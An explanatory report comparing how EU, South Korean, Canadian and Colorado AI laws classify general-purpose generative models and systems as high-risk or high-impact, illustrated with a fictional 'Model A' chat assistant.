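# Classifying general-purpose generative AI models under high-impact and high-risk regulation

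## The laws, the terms and an example model

Risk-based AI regulation classifies AI systems by the harm they could do and sets stricter duties for the riskier classes. Most such laws classify systems by their use, so software that ranks job applicants falls into a stricter class than a spam filter, even if the two use similar techniques.

These laws classify AI systems by use, which works badly for general-purpose generative models. Such a model produces text, images, code or other content, and its tasks can range from drafting a birthday speech to ranking job applicants. When its developer finishes training it, nobody has yet decided what it will be used for.

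The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the European Union law of the same name, describes four levels of risk for AI systems, from banned practices down to minimal risk. Its examples of the high-risk level are all uses, such as sorting CVs for recruitment, scoring exams, and scoring credit in a way that can deny someone a loan. A language model by itself is not among them, though any of these tools could run on one. The Commission's 2021 proposal had only the risk levels. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, the Parliament and the Council of member states added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The final law therefore classifies systems by risk and models by capability.

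The case for a separate scheme rests on where a model's abilities come from. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that training fixes a model's capabilities, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear wherever the model is available. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose critique they discuss, thinks that countries without leading AI developers should govern deployment instead. His objection is mostly about what such countries can enforce against foreign companies, so it doesn't refute the technical point.

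### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a working product or service built on one or more models. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose more precise definitions for neural networks. The model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). The system is the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. For example, a file of parameters and the code that describes the network together form a model, and combining that model with a chat window and a filter for forbidden requests produces a system.

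Legal texts often leave the line between an AI model and an AI system unclear. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, and 43 of an AI model. Many texts define a model only by its relation to a system, or define a subtype, such as the general-purpose model, without defining a model itself.

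The distinction between a model and a system matters because it helps decide who owes a duty. A duty on a model falls on its developer, while a duty on a system can reach a company that builds the model into a product or uses that product. Sun and colleagues discuss cases in China and Italy that illustrate the difference. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components of the system had led the model to produce the obscene content. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly over the personal data used to train its underlying model. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures. These changed the system, but the personal data may have remained in the model.

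A few more terms recur in all three legal texts or in discussion of them. A *developer* builds a model or system and first makes it available; the AI Act usually calls this a "provider". An *operator* runs a system in use. The AI Act gives "operator" a wider meaning and uses *deployer* for a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. A *general-purpose AI system*, such as a chat assistant, is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes.

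### Three ways to classify

Classifying by intended use means checking a developer's instructions, marketing, terms and technical documents to see whether it offers a system for a use that a law treats as risky. Classifying by breadth of design means judging whether a model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and go into many different systems, however any one customer uses it. Classifying by capability or training compute means measuring how powerful a model is, either through tests or by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

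The AI Act uses all three. It classifies a system as *high-risk* based on its intended use or its role in a regulated product, and a model as general-purpose based on its breadth. A general-purpose model can then move into a stricter class, the *model with systemic risk*, based on its capability, with training compute as a stand-in. One product can therefore carry two labels. For example, a recruitment tool may be a high-risk system while the model inside it falls under the rules for general-purpose models.

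South Korea's law and Canada's lapsed bill use *high-impact system* for roughly what the EU calls a high-risk system. The AI Act uses the similar phrase "high-impact capabilities" differently, for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed this timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The reason given in its recitals is that compliance was more burdensome than expected, because the technical standards that developers need were late, as were the national arrangements for supervision and for checking conformity. According to the European Parliament briefing, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised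 standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibited practices |
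| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; governance rules; penalties, except fines on developers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the bulk of the transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, subject to conditions; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
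| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models last, but it took effect first. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025, while a company that turns one into a CV-sorting tool has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements, around which the Commission designed the law. The postponement covers only the high-risk chapter. White & Case stress that the transparency duties for AI systems mostly kept their date of 2 August 2026.

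### South Korea's three tracks

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, distinguishes three tracks:

- *Generative AI*. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses AI, and may have to label what it produces, with clearer labels for realistic images, video and audio that leave the service.
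- *High-impact AI*. Operators need measures such as a risk management plan, safeguards for users, human oversight and records.
- *Large-scale advanced AI*. Developers of systems above a training-compute threshold that also meet other criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks.

The second track classifies a model by its use, and the third starts from compute. The generative track has a simpler test, the kind of output, which a chat assistant meets whatever its purpose or power. The tracks can overlap, so a company has to check a product against each one.

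A wrong classification has mild consequences for now, because the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least a year, except in grave cases such as loss of life. The boundary of the high-impact class was still among the open issues for industry after the Act's first six months, according to a review in the newspaper 이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). An amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026 dealt with other matters, including support for people at a disadvantage in using AI and a duty on public bodies to consider AI products first. In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won still argued that the law does not make clear who must carry out which duties for which AI, according to 김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, a report for the technology outlet ZDNet Korea.

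The classes may also change. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would add AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation and personnel management to the high-impact class. Another would let the state designate and manage individual models that could gravely endanger national security or public safety; its sponsors consider the present rules on high-impact AI too general to address that danger. On 6 November, the government's national AI strategy committee also decided to revise the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security, according to 김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

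### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada has no comparable law in force. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained two acts on privacy and data protection. According to the parliamentary record, the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the House of Commons approved the bill at second reading on 24 April 2023 and referred it to committee. The committee held 34 meetings on it between September 2023 and September 2024, but the bill never reached the next stage. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025.

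Even if Parliament had passed AIDA, developers would not have known straight away which systems were high-impact, because the government planned to define the criteria later, in regulations. It explained its thinking in a companion document, archived online as AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022). The plan allowed two years after the bill's passage for consultation, drafting and a transition. The bill is worth studying because it attached duties to particular activities in a system's life cycle, so that each business would answer for the risks at its own stage.

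In the companion document, the government also reasoned that a published open-source model is not a complete AI system, so distributing one would not trigger the duties that come with making a system available for use. Anyone who released a fully working high-impact system would have those duties, even if access to it was free and open.

No successor to AIDA has appeared among the government's recent digital bills. The closest is Bill C-36, which had its first reading on 15 June 2026 and was at second reading in late August. Its long title, given in the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), covers privacy and consumer data and includes no AI act. According to the online AI Governance Tracker, the bill carries forward the privacy half of C-27 and includes rules on automated decision-making, but leaves out AIDA.

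Five days earlier, the government had introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34 (Government of Canada, 2026). The bill would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more work needed*, 2026). It could cover a general-purpose chat assistant as an online service, but not as a member of a high-impact class. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, told reporters that with these bills the government has the tools it needs (The Logic, 2026). That makes an early return of AIDA look unlikely.

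### How other countries define general-purpose AI

The EU and South Korea have unusually extensive binding law on powerful models. Schwab and colleagues examined nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer, so the United States and China are absent. By 30 July 2026, seventeen of the twenty had at least one official definition of general-purpose AI or of a recognised subclass such as generative AI. The exceptions were Peru, South Africa and Switzerland.

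Most of these definitions appear in guidance and strategy papers. Only five of the twenty binding instruments surveyed define general-purpose AI: the EU AI Act, South Korea's Basic Act and its decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. The other fifteen impose duties that affect general-purpose AI without defining it.

Schwab and colleagues checked 52 definitions for six features, such as large scale, training on vast unlabelled data, and the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Just over two thirds leave out the variety of tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Many instead define generative AI by its output, as does Canada's only definition, which appears in non-binding guidance. The EU's definitions cover all six features, but a high score was to be expected because the researchers drew their list partly from the AI Act.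 South Korea's definitions cover four, but not the variety of tasks. The researchers relied on AI-assisted translation of the Korean texts, with expert checks, but the result is consistent with the three tracks, none of which depends on the range of tasks a model can perform.

In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions with a definition, a model is classified by whether a written description fits it or the content it produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, add a capability trigger and a power for the authorities to designate a model. Only the EU separates general-purpose models from general-purpose systems in binding law. Elsewhere, a developer may be unable to tell whether a rule applies to training a model, running a product built on it, or both.

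### Model A, a fictional example

Model A is a fictional general-purpose generative model with 200 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. Those two numbers are enough to roughly estimate its training compute, but not to determine what people will use it for.

The developer releases Model A to the public in three steps. It first sells a chat assistant. At this stage it alone controls the model, the chat window, the filters and the terms of use. It develops both the model and the system, and it also runs the service.

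Next, the developer sells access through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to Model A and receive its answers. The model still runs on the developer's servers, but customers now build their own systems and choose what those systems are for. One might make a translation tool and another a program that screens job applications. The developer may know little about either beyond the requests it receives.

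Finally, the developer releases the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. People can now run Model A on their own machines, retrain it or remove its safety tuning, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or switch off their copies.

The legal position changes across the three steps, even though the model's parameters and training compute can stay the same. In the EU, the model rules can apply from the first step, while the job-screening program raises the separate question of a high-risk use. In South Korea, the chat assistant falls into the generative track on the day it launches. Under the Canadian government's reading of AIDA, the last step could have carried the fewest duties for the developer because open-source weights alone are not a system, even though the developer has the least control after that step.

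## Classifying a system by its intended uses

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on how its developer describes its *intended purpose*. The Act defines this as the use, including its context and conditions, that the developer specifies in instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, also contains the definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

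Article 6 of the Act contains the test for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how the Commission interprets it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The law firm Jones Day still expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

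A developer works through five questions:

1. Is the product an AI system at all?
2. Is it a safety component of a regulated product, or a regulated product itself (Article 6(1))?
3. If not, does any intended use appear in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses (Article 6(2))?
4. If one does, does an exception apply (Article 6(3))?
5. Does the system profile people, which rules the exception out?

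The developer has to answer the questions about a system's intended uses before putting it on the market, so a system can be classified as high-risk before anyone has used it for a high-risk purpose.

### AI systems and regulated products

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A chat assistant easily qualifies. A payroll formula in a spreadsheet does not, because it infers nothing. Model weights alone also fall outside the definition until someone builds a system around them.

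Checking for banned practices makes sense at this point. The EU bans software that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies many other emotion recognition systems as high-risk. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a vendor of compliance software, warns that a team that starts with Annex III may prepare a full compliance file for a system it is not allowed to deploy.

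Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk when two conditions hold. The system must be a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements.

A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, as with software that triggers an emergency stop, or if its failure may endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. Secure Privacy cites an example from the draft, a program that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The manufacturer sells it to save energy, but it counts as a safety component because a malfunction could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning.

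The European Union's July 2026 amendment tried to narrow this category. According to its recitals, the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk, and functions that serve only user assistance, convenience, efficiency or automation are not safety functions. The amended definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, so the gas program would remain a safety component. The change mostly helps developers whose software can fail without endangering anyone.

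The condition about outside assessment also exempts fewer systems than it may appear to. Some product laws let a manufacturer follow harmonised standards instead of hiring an outside body. Jones Day read the draft to mean that taking this option does not by itself remove the AI system from the high-risk class. According to the amendment's recitals, the manufacturer keeps this option even when the system is high-risk. The amendment also moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

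Article 6(1) matters for general-purpose models mainly when a manufacturer builds one into a device, because an office assistant sold on its own is not part of another product. Most of the difficulty in classifying these models comes from Annex III.

### The uses in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment
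- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Each of these areas contains a closed list of uses, and only those uses count as high-risk. The Commission can add or remove uses through delegated acts (secondary legislation that it adopts itself), and it must review the lists every year.

Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission reads "evaluate" broadly, to include any system that appreciably influences the hiring decision, for example by drawing up a shortlist. A tool that compares CVs with a job description and labels each candidate a high or low fit is therefore high-risk, even if recruiters can overrule it.

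A tool that compares a CV with a job description for the candidate is not high-risk, unlike one that does so for the employer. The draft's examples include systems that help people tailor their CVs to a vacancy or find the most suitable vacancies. These fall outside the high-risk class because the candidate controls the tool and the employer never sees its recommendations. The two tasks are technically almost the same, and a general-purpose assistant can do both with the same two documents.

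A system's class also depends on whom it assesses and on whose behalf it is used. Scoring a person's creditworthiness is a listed use, but scoring a company from its balance sheet is not, even when the lender also considers the owner as backing for the loan. An accounting firm that searches for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting on its own behalf, so its software does not count as a law enforcement system.

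Human involvement does not affect classification at this stage. In the Commission's view, a person who checks the output cannot change the system's intended purpose, and human oversight is already one of the duties that come with high-risk status. Developers also can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting the work between components. The Commission treats AI components that jointly influence a decision about someone as one system, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. For example, if one component extracts facts from CVs and another uses those facts to rank the candidates, both belong to a high-risk system.

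### The exceptions, and the bar on profiling

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk classification by meeting any one of four exceptions. These exist because some tasks within a sensitive process have no real influence on its outcome. The Commission wants developers to read the exceptions narrowly, because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. The draft illustrates each one, mostly with examples from hiring and public administration.

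| Exception | A system that qualifies | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checks an applicant's bar membership number against an official register | Scoring applicants or ranking their documents by usefulness |
| Improving finished human work | Flags errors or contradictions in a completed document | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Audits anonymised hiring records for bias | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
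| Preparatory task | Gives an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

Human involvement is relevant here only as evidence about the task. A developer can cite it to show that the system performs a procedural or preparatory task, or improves finished work. A ranking tool does not become procedural just because its instructions require a person to approve every result.

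The boundaries are hard to apply. The draft itself describes software that organises CVs into a searchable database as performing a narrow procedural task, but mistakenly cites the provision on preparatory tasks. A preparatory task comes before the assessment, while a procedural task can take place during it.

Job descriptions are a more serious problem for a general-purpose assistant. Under the draft, a system that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. A system that works out the required qualifications from a general description of the post is high-risk, because those requirements influence who can get the job. With a chat assistant, a few words in the user's request can determine which case applies. Someone who types "write an advert for an accountant" has asked the assistant to work out the qualifications, probably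 without noticing.

None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act borrows the term "profiling" from data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Ranking job applicants by suitability is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be, because it need not involve prediction or judgement.

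The people profiled need not be the ones the process is about. In one of the draft's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions, which would normally fit the exception for detecting patterns. The system stays high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

A developer decides for itself whether an exception applies, and the authorities can review that decision later. It must record its reasons before the system goes on the market and enter the system in a public EU database. The July amendment shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register.

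### Systems sold for every purpose

This test works well for a product with a few stated uses, but the developer of a general-purpose system may state none or claim that the system can do everything. In paragraph 12 of the draft's general principles, the European Commission explains how it would treat such a developer.

The Commission assesses a system's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, promotional material and technical documentation together. If these present the system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will take its intended purpose to include high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission considers this particularly likely where a high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given the system's capabilities.

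If a developer's examples or product positioning promote a high-risk use, the Commission considers it insufficient merely to exclude that use in the terms of service. It expects clear, concrete and consistent limits across all the developer's materials.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, thinks the paragraph effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and may set a demanding standard. Many developers of general-purpose AI advertise uses in human resources, recruitment, legal research and public decision-making, all of which relate to areas in Annex III. These companies would have to stop advertising some of these uses or accept the duties for high-risk systems.

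The argument for paragraph 12 is that a developer should not profit from a use while disclaiming it in the small print. Without such a rule, companies with the most widely used systems could avoid the high-risk class by being vague about intended uses. A chat assistant would then have none of the heavy duties that apply to a narrow recruitment tool, even if it did the same job for more employers.

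The Commission counts foreseeable uses as intended ones unless the developer excludes them. The argument against this rests on the Act's definitions. The Act defines intended purpose as the use *specified* in the developer's materials, and a developer that never mentions recruitment has not obviously specified it. The Commission's approach also blurs the Act's distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

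The objection is strongest when a developer describes its assistant modestly and says nothing about hiring. It is much weaker when the developer promises help with every task at work, because such a broad promise naturally includes hiring. It fails when the developer advertises CV screening, because the statutory definition includes promotional material. A court could therefore reject the Commission's treatment of silence and still agree with it about advertisements.

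The guidelines are still a draft. The Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared on 19 May. The Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July, according to its help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which surveys developments up to 24 November, covers a new draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights but no final guidelines on classification. Paragraph 12 therefore appears unchanged since May, and the duties for Annex III systems begin in about a year.

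### The rejected alternative: high-risk by default

Paragraph 12 resembles a rule that the EU's legislators considered and dropped. In December 2022, the Council adopted a negotiating position that would have applied the high-risk requirements, in an adapted form, to any general-purpose system that could be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. Since nearly any capable language model could be used this way, the rule would have come close to making the whole category high-risk by default.

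The Council's text exempted developers that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions or accompanying information. They had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system.

In early 2023, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, proposed adding text generators to Annex III if a reader could mistake their output for human writing. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would place many harmless activities in the high-risk class. The position that Parliament adopted in June 2023 instead set separate duties for "foundation models", its term for large models that can be adapted to many tasks. The final Act took the same approach in its chapter on general-purpose models.

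Supporters of broad coverage based their argument on the original developer's control over the model. In an April 2023 policy brief, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, and dozens of other signatories pointed out that the original developer chooses the training data and the design. They argued that a company that later builds a product on the model may be unable to find or fix the flaws it inherits. They also warned that developers would use standard disclaimers to escape responsibility.

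Opponents of classifying general-purpose models as high-risk by default argued that risk depends on how a model is used. OpenAI told EU officials in a 2022 paper that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. Compliance would also have been difficult, because high-risk duties include finding and reducing the risks of a system in its intended use, and a developer can hardly do that for every use of a model that drafts emails, translates recipes and explains tax forms. A default high-risk classification would have produced a great deal of paperwork about harmless uses.

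A separate set of duties for models was a reasonable compromise because both sides had a point. It addresses the argument from control without treating every use as dangerous. But it also makes paragraph 12 harder to defend. In non-binding guidance, the Commission now proposes to treat these systems as high-risk by default unless their developers exclude high-risk uses, much like the rule the Council failed to get into the law. A developer challenging the paragraph in court could cite that history. The Commission could reply that its rule covers only systems that developers market broadly, not every system capable of a high-risk use.

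### Canada: general-purpose and high-impact at once

In November 2023 Canada's government stopped leaving the high-impact criteria to later regulations. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, sent the parliamentary committee a set of amendments to AIDA, which later lapsed with the bill. They included a schedule of seven classes of use:

1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal
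2. decisions about whether to provide services to a person, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority
3. the use of biometric information to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
4. the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms, including search engines
5. health care and emergency services, apart from uses covered by medical device law
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a person in a case before them
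7. assistance to police and other peace officers in their law enforcement work

The schedule partly overlapped with Annex III. Its fourth class would have covered social media feeds and search results, which Annex III does not list as such. Unlike Annex III, the schedule had no separate class for education, migration or critical infrastructure.

A system was high-impact if one could reasonably conclude that "at least one" of its intended uses fell within a class. An assistant with a hundred harmless uses and one in recruitment would therefore have qualified. The word "reasonably" made the test objective, so a developer could not have settled the question by declaring its private intentions.

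The amendments also created a category of general-purpose systems, broadly those designed for many fields and purposes, and a system could belong to both categories at once. Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models, objected to this overlap and wanted each system to belong to only one category.

The government wanted a separate category because a general-purpose system can end up in uses its developer never contemplated, so some safeguards must be in place before those uses are known. This reasoning supports double status, because a developer that designs a system for many purposes creates a risk of unforeseen uses, and if it also offers the system for hiring, it creates a known risk to job applicants. With a single label, one of these risks would have had no duties of its own. Cohere's position would have been simpler for companies, since a developer would have had only one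 set of duties to follow, but it would have required choosing between two accurate descriptions of the same system. The EU avoids this choice by applying the general-purpose label to the model and the high-risk label to the system.

### South Korea and Colorado: classification by actual use

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines a list of areas with a test of seriousness. High-impact AI is an AI system that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and that somebody uses in one of the listed areas. These are:

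- energy supply
- drinking water
- the provision of health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- assessments with a major effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect people, such as checking eligibility for public services
- the assessment of pupils in early childhood, primary and secondary education

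The government can add areas to the list by decree. The list gives more space to physical infrastructure than Canada's does. Its entry on hiring and loans is open-ended, because it names them only as examples of assessments that affect a person's rights.

Unlike the EU's definition, the Korean definition refers to the area where people use a system. A developer's advertisement may be good evidence of that use, but it is not part of the definition. A general-purpose assistant could therefore be high-impact in one company's hiring department and an ordinary generative AI service in another office. This avoids a debate about what "any office task" includes, but developers have more difficulty knowing a system's class on the day of release, which is consistent with Korean industry's complaints that the boundary is unclear.

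The US state of Colorado took a similar approach in its 2024 AI act, which treated a system as high-risk if, when deployed, it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. Such decisions concerned matters like employment, education, lending, housing, insurance and health care. The definition excluded technology, such as chatbots, that communicates with consumers in natural language to give information, make recommendations and answer questions, as long as it was subject to an acceptable-use policy against discriminatory or harmful content.

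The Colorado exemption was narrower than it seems, although it resembles the disclaimer that the European Commission refuses to accept. It no longer applied once the chatbot became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so a company that let a chatbot choose its interview candidates could not have relied on the policy. The policy also had to address the content that the chatbot generated, which is different from excluding a use such as recruitment.

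The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, after failing to agree on substantive changes, the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 and left the text to be reconsidered in the 2026 session. The chatbot provision is therefore best read as part of the 2024 version.

### Model A's chat assistant under three descriptions

Suppose that Model A's developer sells its chat assistant in the EU as a tool for "any office task", and that its materials exclude no uses. The assistant is an AI system and is not part of a regulated product. Sorting job applications is an office task, Model A can do it, and some customers' personnel departments will predictably try to use it for this. On the Commission's reading, the assistant is high-risk. No exception applies, because ranking applicants by suitability is profiling.

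If the developer excludes CV screening, it has to state the exclusion in the instructions, terms, technical documentation and advertising to satisfy the Commission. It should also change the slogan, since "any office task" contradicts the exclusion. The draft calls for clear descriptions of the limits but does not require the assistant to refuse CV-screening requests. A filter that blocked them would still make the exclusion more believable.

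Consistently excluding CV screening would not be enough. Offices also evaluate employees' performance, allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour, score loan applicants and decide who receives public benefits. All of these can be high-risk uses, and the developer has not excluded them or the rest of recruitment, including job adverts in which the assistant chooses the qualifications. The developer needs an exclusion that covers each use listed in Annex III. If it writes one and keeps to it, the assistant is not high-risk, and a customer who uses it to screen CVs anyway may take on the developer's duties for that use.

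In the third case, the terms of service still prohibit CV screening, but an online advertisement shows a manager uploading forty CVs to the assistant and receiving a shortlist of five. The assistant is high-risk because the Act itself counts promotional material as evidence of the intended purpose, so this result doesn't depend on paragraph 12. The manager in the advertisement makes the final choice, but this doesn't change the classification.

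Under the July amendment, a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An assistant whose developer regularly replaces the underlying model may soon lose this exemption.

Canada's amendments would probably have led to similar answers. The advertisement would have made the assistant high-impact, and one could reasonably have read "any office task" to include hiring. With CV screening excluded, the developer would still have had to consider other employment decisions and decisions about services. The assistant would have been a general-purpose system in all three cases.

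The wording of the advertisement would have mattered less in South Korea and under Colorado's 2024 act, where the assistant's actual use matters more. The developer's exclusion does not change the assistant's effect on applicants if an employer lets it determine who gets an interview. Nor does the advertisement alone make the assistant a hiring system if every customer uses it only to draft letters.

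## Classifying a model by its breadth, capabilities and training compute

The developer of Model A can move its chat assistant into another class by changing how it advertises the assistant, but the underlying model stays the same. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to that model regardless of marketing. The developer has to decide whether the model is general-purpose, and then whether it belongs in a stricter class for the most capable models. Canada's bill also had a category based on breadth, but it applied to systems rather than models.

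### Two definitions of breadth

The amendments that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) sent to the parliamentary committee classify an AI system as general-purpose if its developer designed it to serve, or be adaptable to, a wide variety of fields and purposes, including uses "not contemplated during the system's development". A developer therefore could not have avoided this classification by saying that it never thought of a particular use.

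Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the developer places the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before any release.

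These definitions usually agree, but they can give different results. An assistant that its developer designed for every office task would have been general-purpose in Canada even if it worked poorly, but the model inside it might fail the EU test because it does nothing competently. A model trained only to write software might turn out to translate, summarise and give legal explanations too. That model could meet the EU definition, but a system built on it and designed only for programmers might not have met Canada's.

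### Canada's view of generative AI in 2023

Carole Piovesan, a lawyer, told the committee that the industry minister had proposed defining general-purpose AI as high-impact, according to the record on openparliament.ca. The government's documents from that year don't propose this definition.

The Government of Canada's *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (August 2023), a draft voluntary code, called for a broader assessment of safety risks for generative systems than for systems with more specific uses. The government also planned to prioritize regulating generative AI once AIDA became law, but it did not describe these systems as high-impact.

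The final code, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) published in September, says that advanced generative systems have a "distinctly broad risk profile" because of the breadth of their training data, their range of potential uses and the scale of their deployment. It mentions high-impact systems only as a group to which many of the same measures could apply. It notes that a generative system adapted to one job, such as customer service, generally presents a narrower range of risks.

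In the October letter that Piovesan was discussing, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) wrote that systems like ChatGPT could be regulated as high-impact, but that stakeholders considered them distinct enough to deserve their own recognition. The minister therefore proposed separate duties for them. The law firm Bennett Jones summarised the letter in the same way in *Minister of Innovation Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments*.

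The November amendments followed this plan, so breadth alone would not have made a system high-impact. The ministry expected many developers of general-purpose systems to take measures against high-impact uses. Cohere still considered the high-impact class too broad and asked for it to be limited to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Before November, the government could have reached a different result through regulations. AGORA's copy of the earlier companion document lists scale of use and difficulty of opting out among the factors for high-impact status. A popular chat assistant is used on a large scale, and it may also be difficult to opt out of if an employer requires staff to use it.

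### The EU's 10²³ criterion

"Significant generality" is hard to check, and the AI Act does not list the tasks a model must perform. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide an indicative criterion instead. A model should count as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text.

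The 10²³ FLOP figure is based on Recital 98 of the Act, an explanatory passage without binding force of its own. The recital treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. The Commission considers 10²³ FLOP typical for training a model of that size. It chose language as the kind of output because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers no other kind equally versatile.

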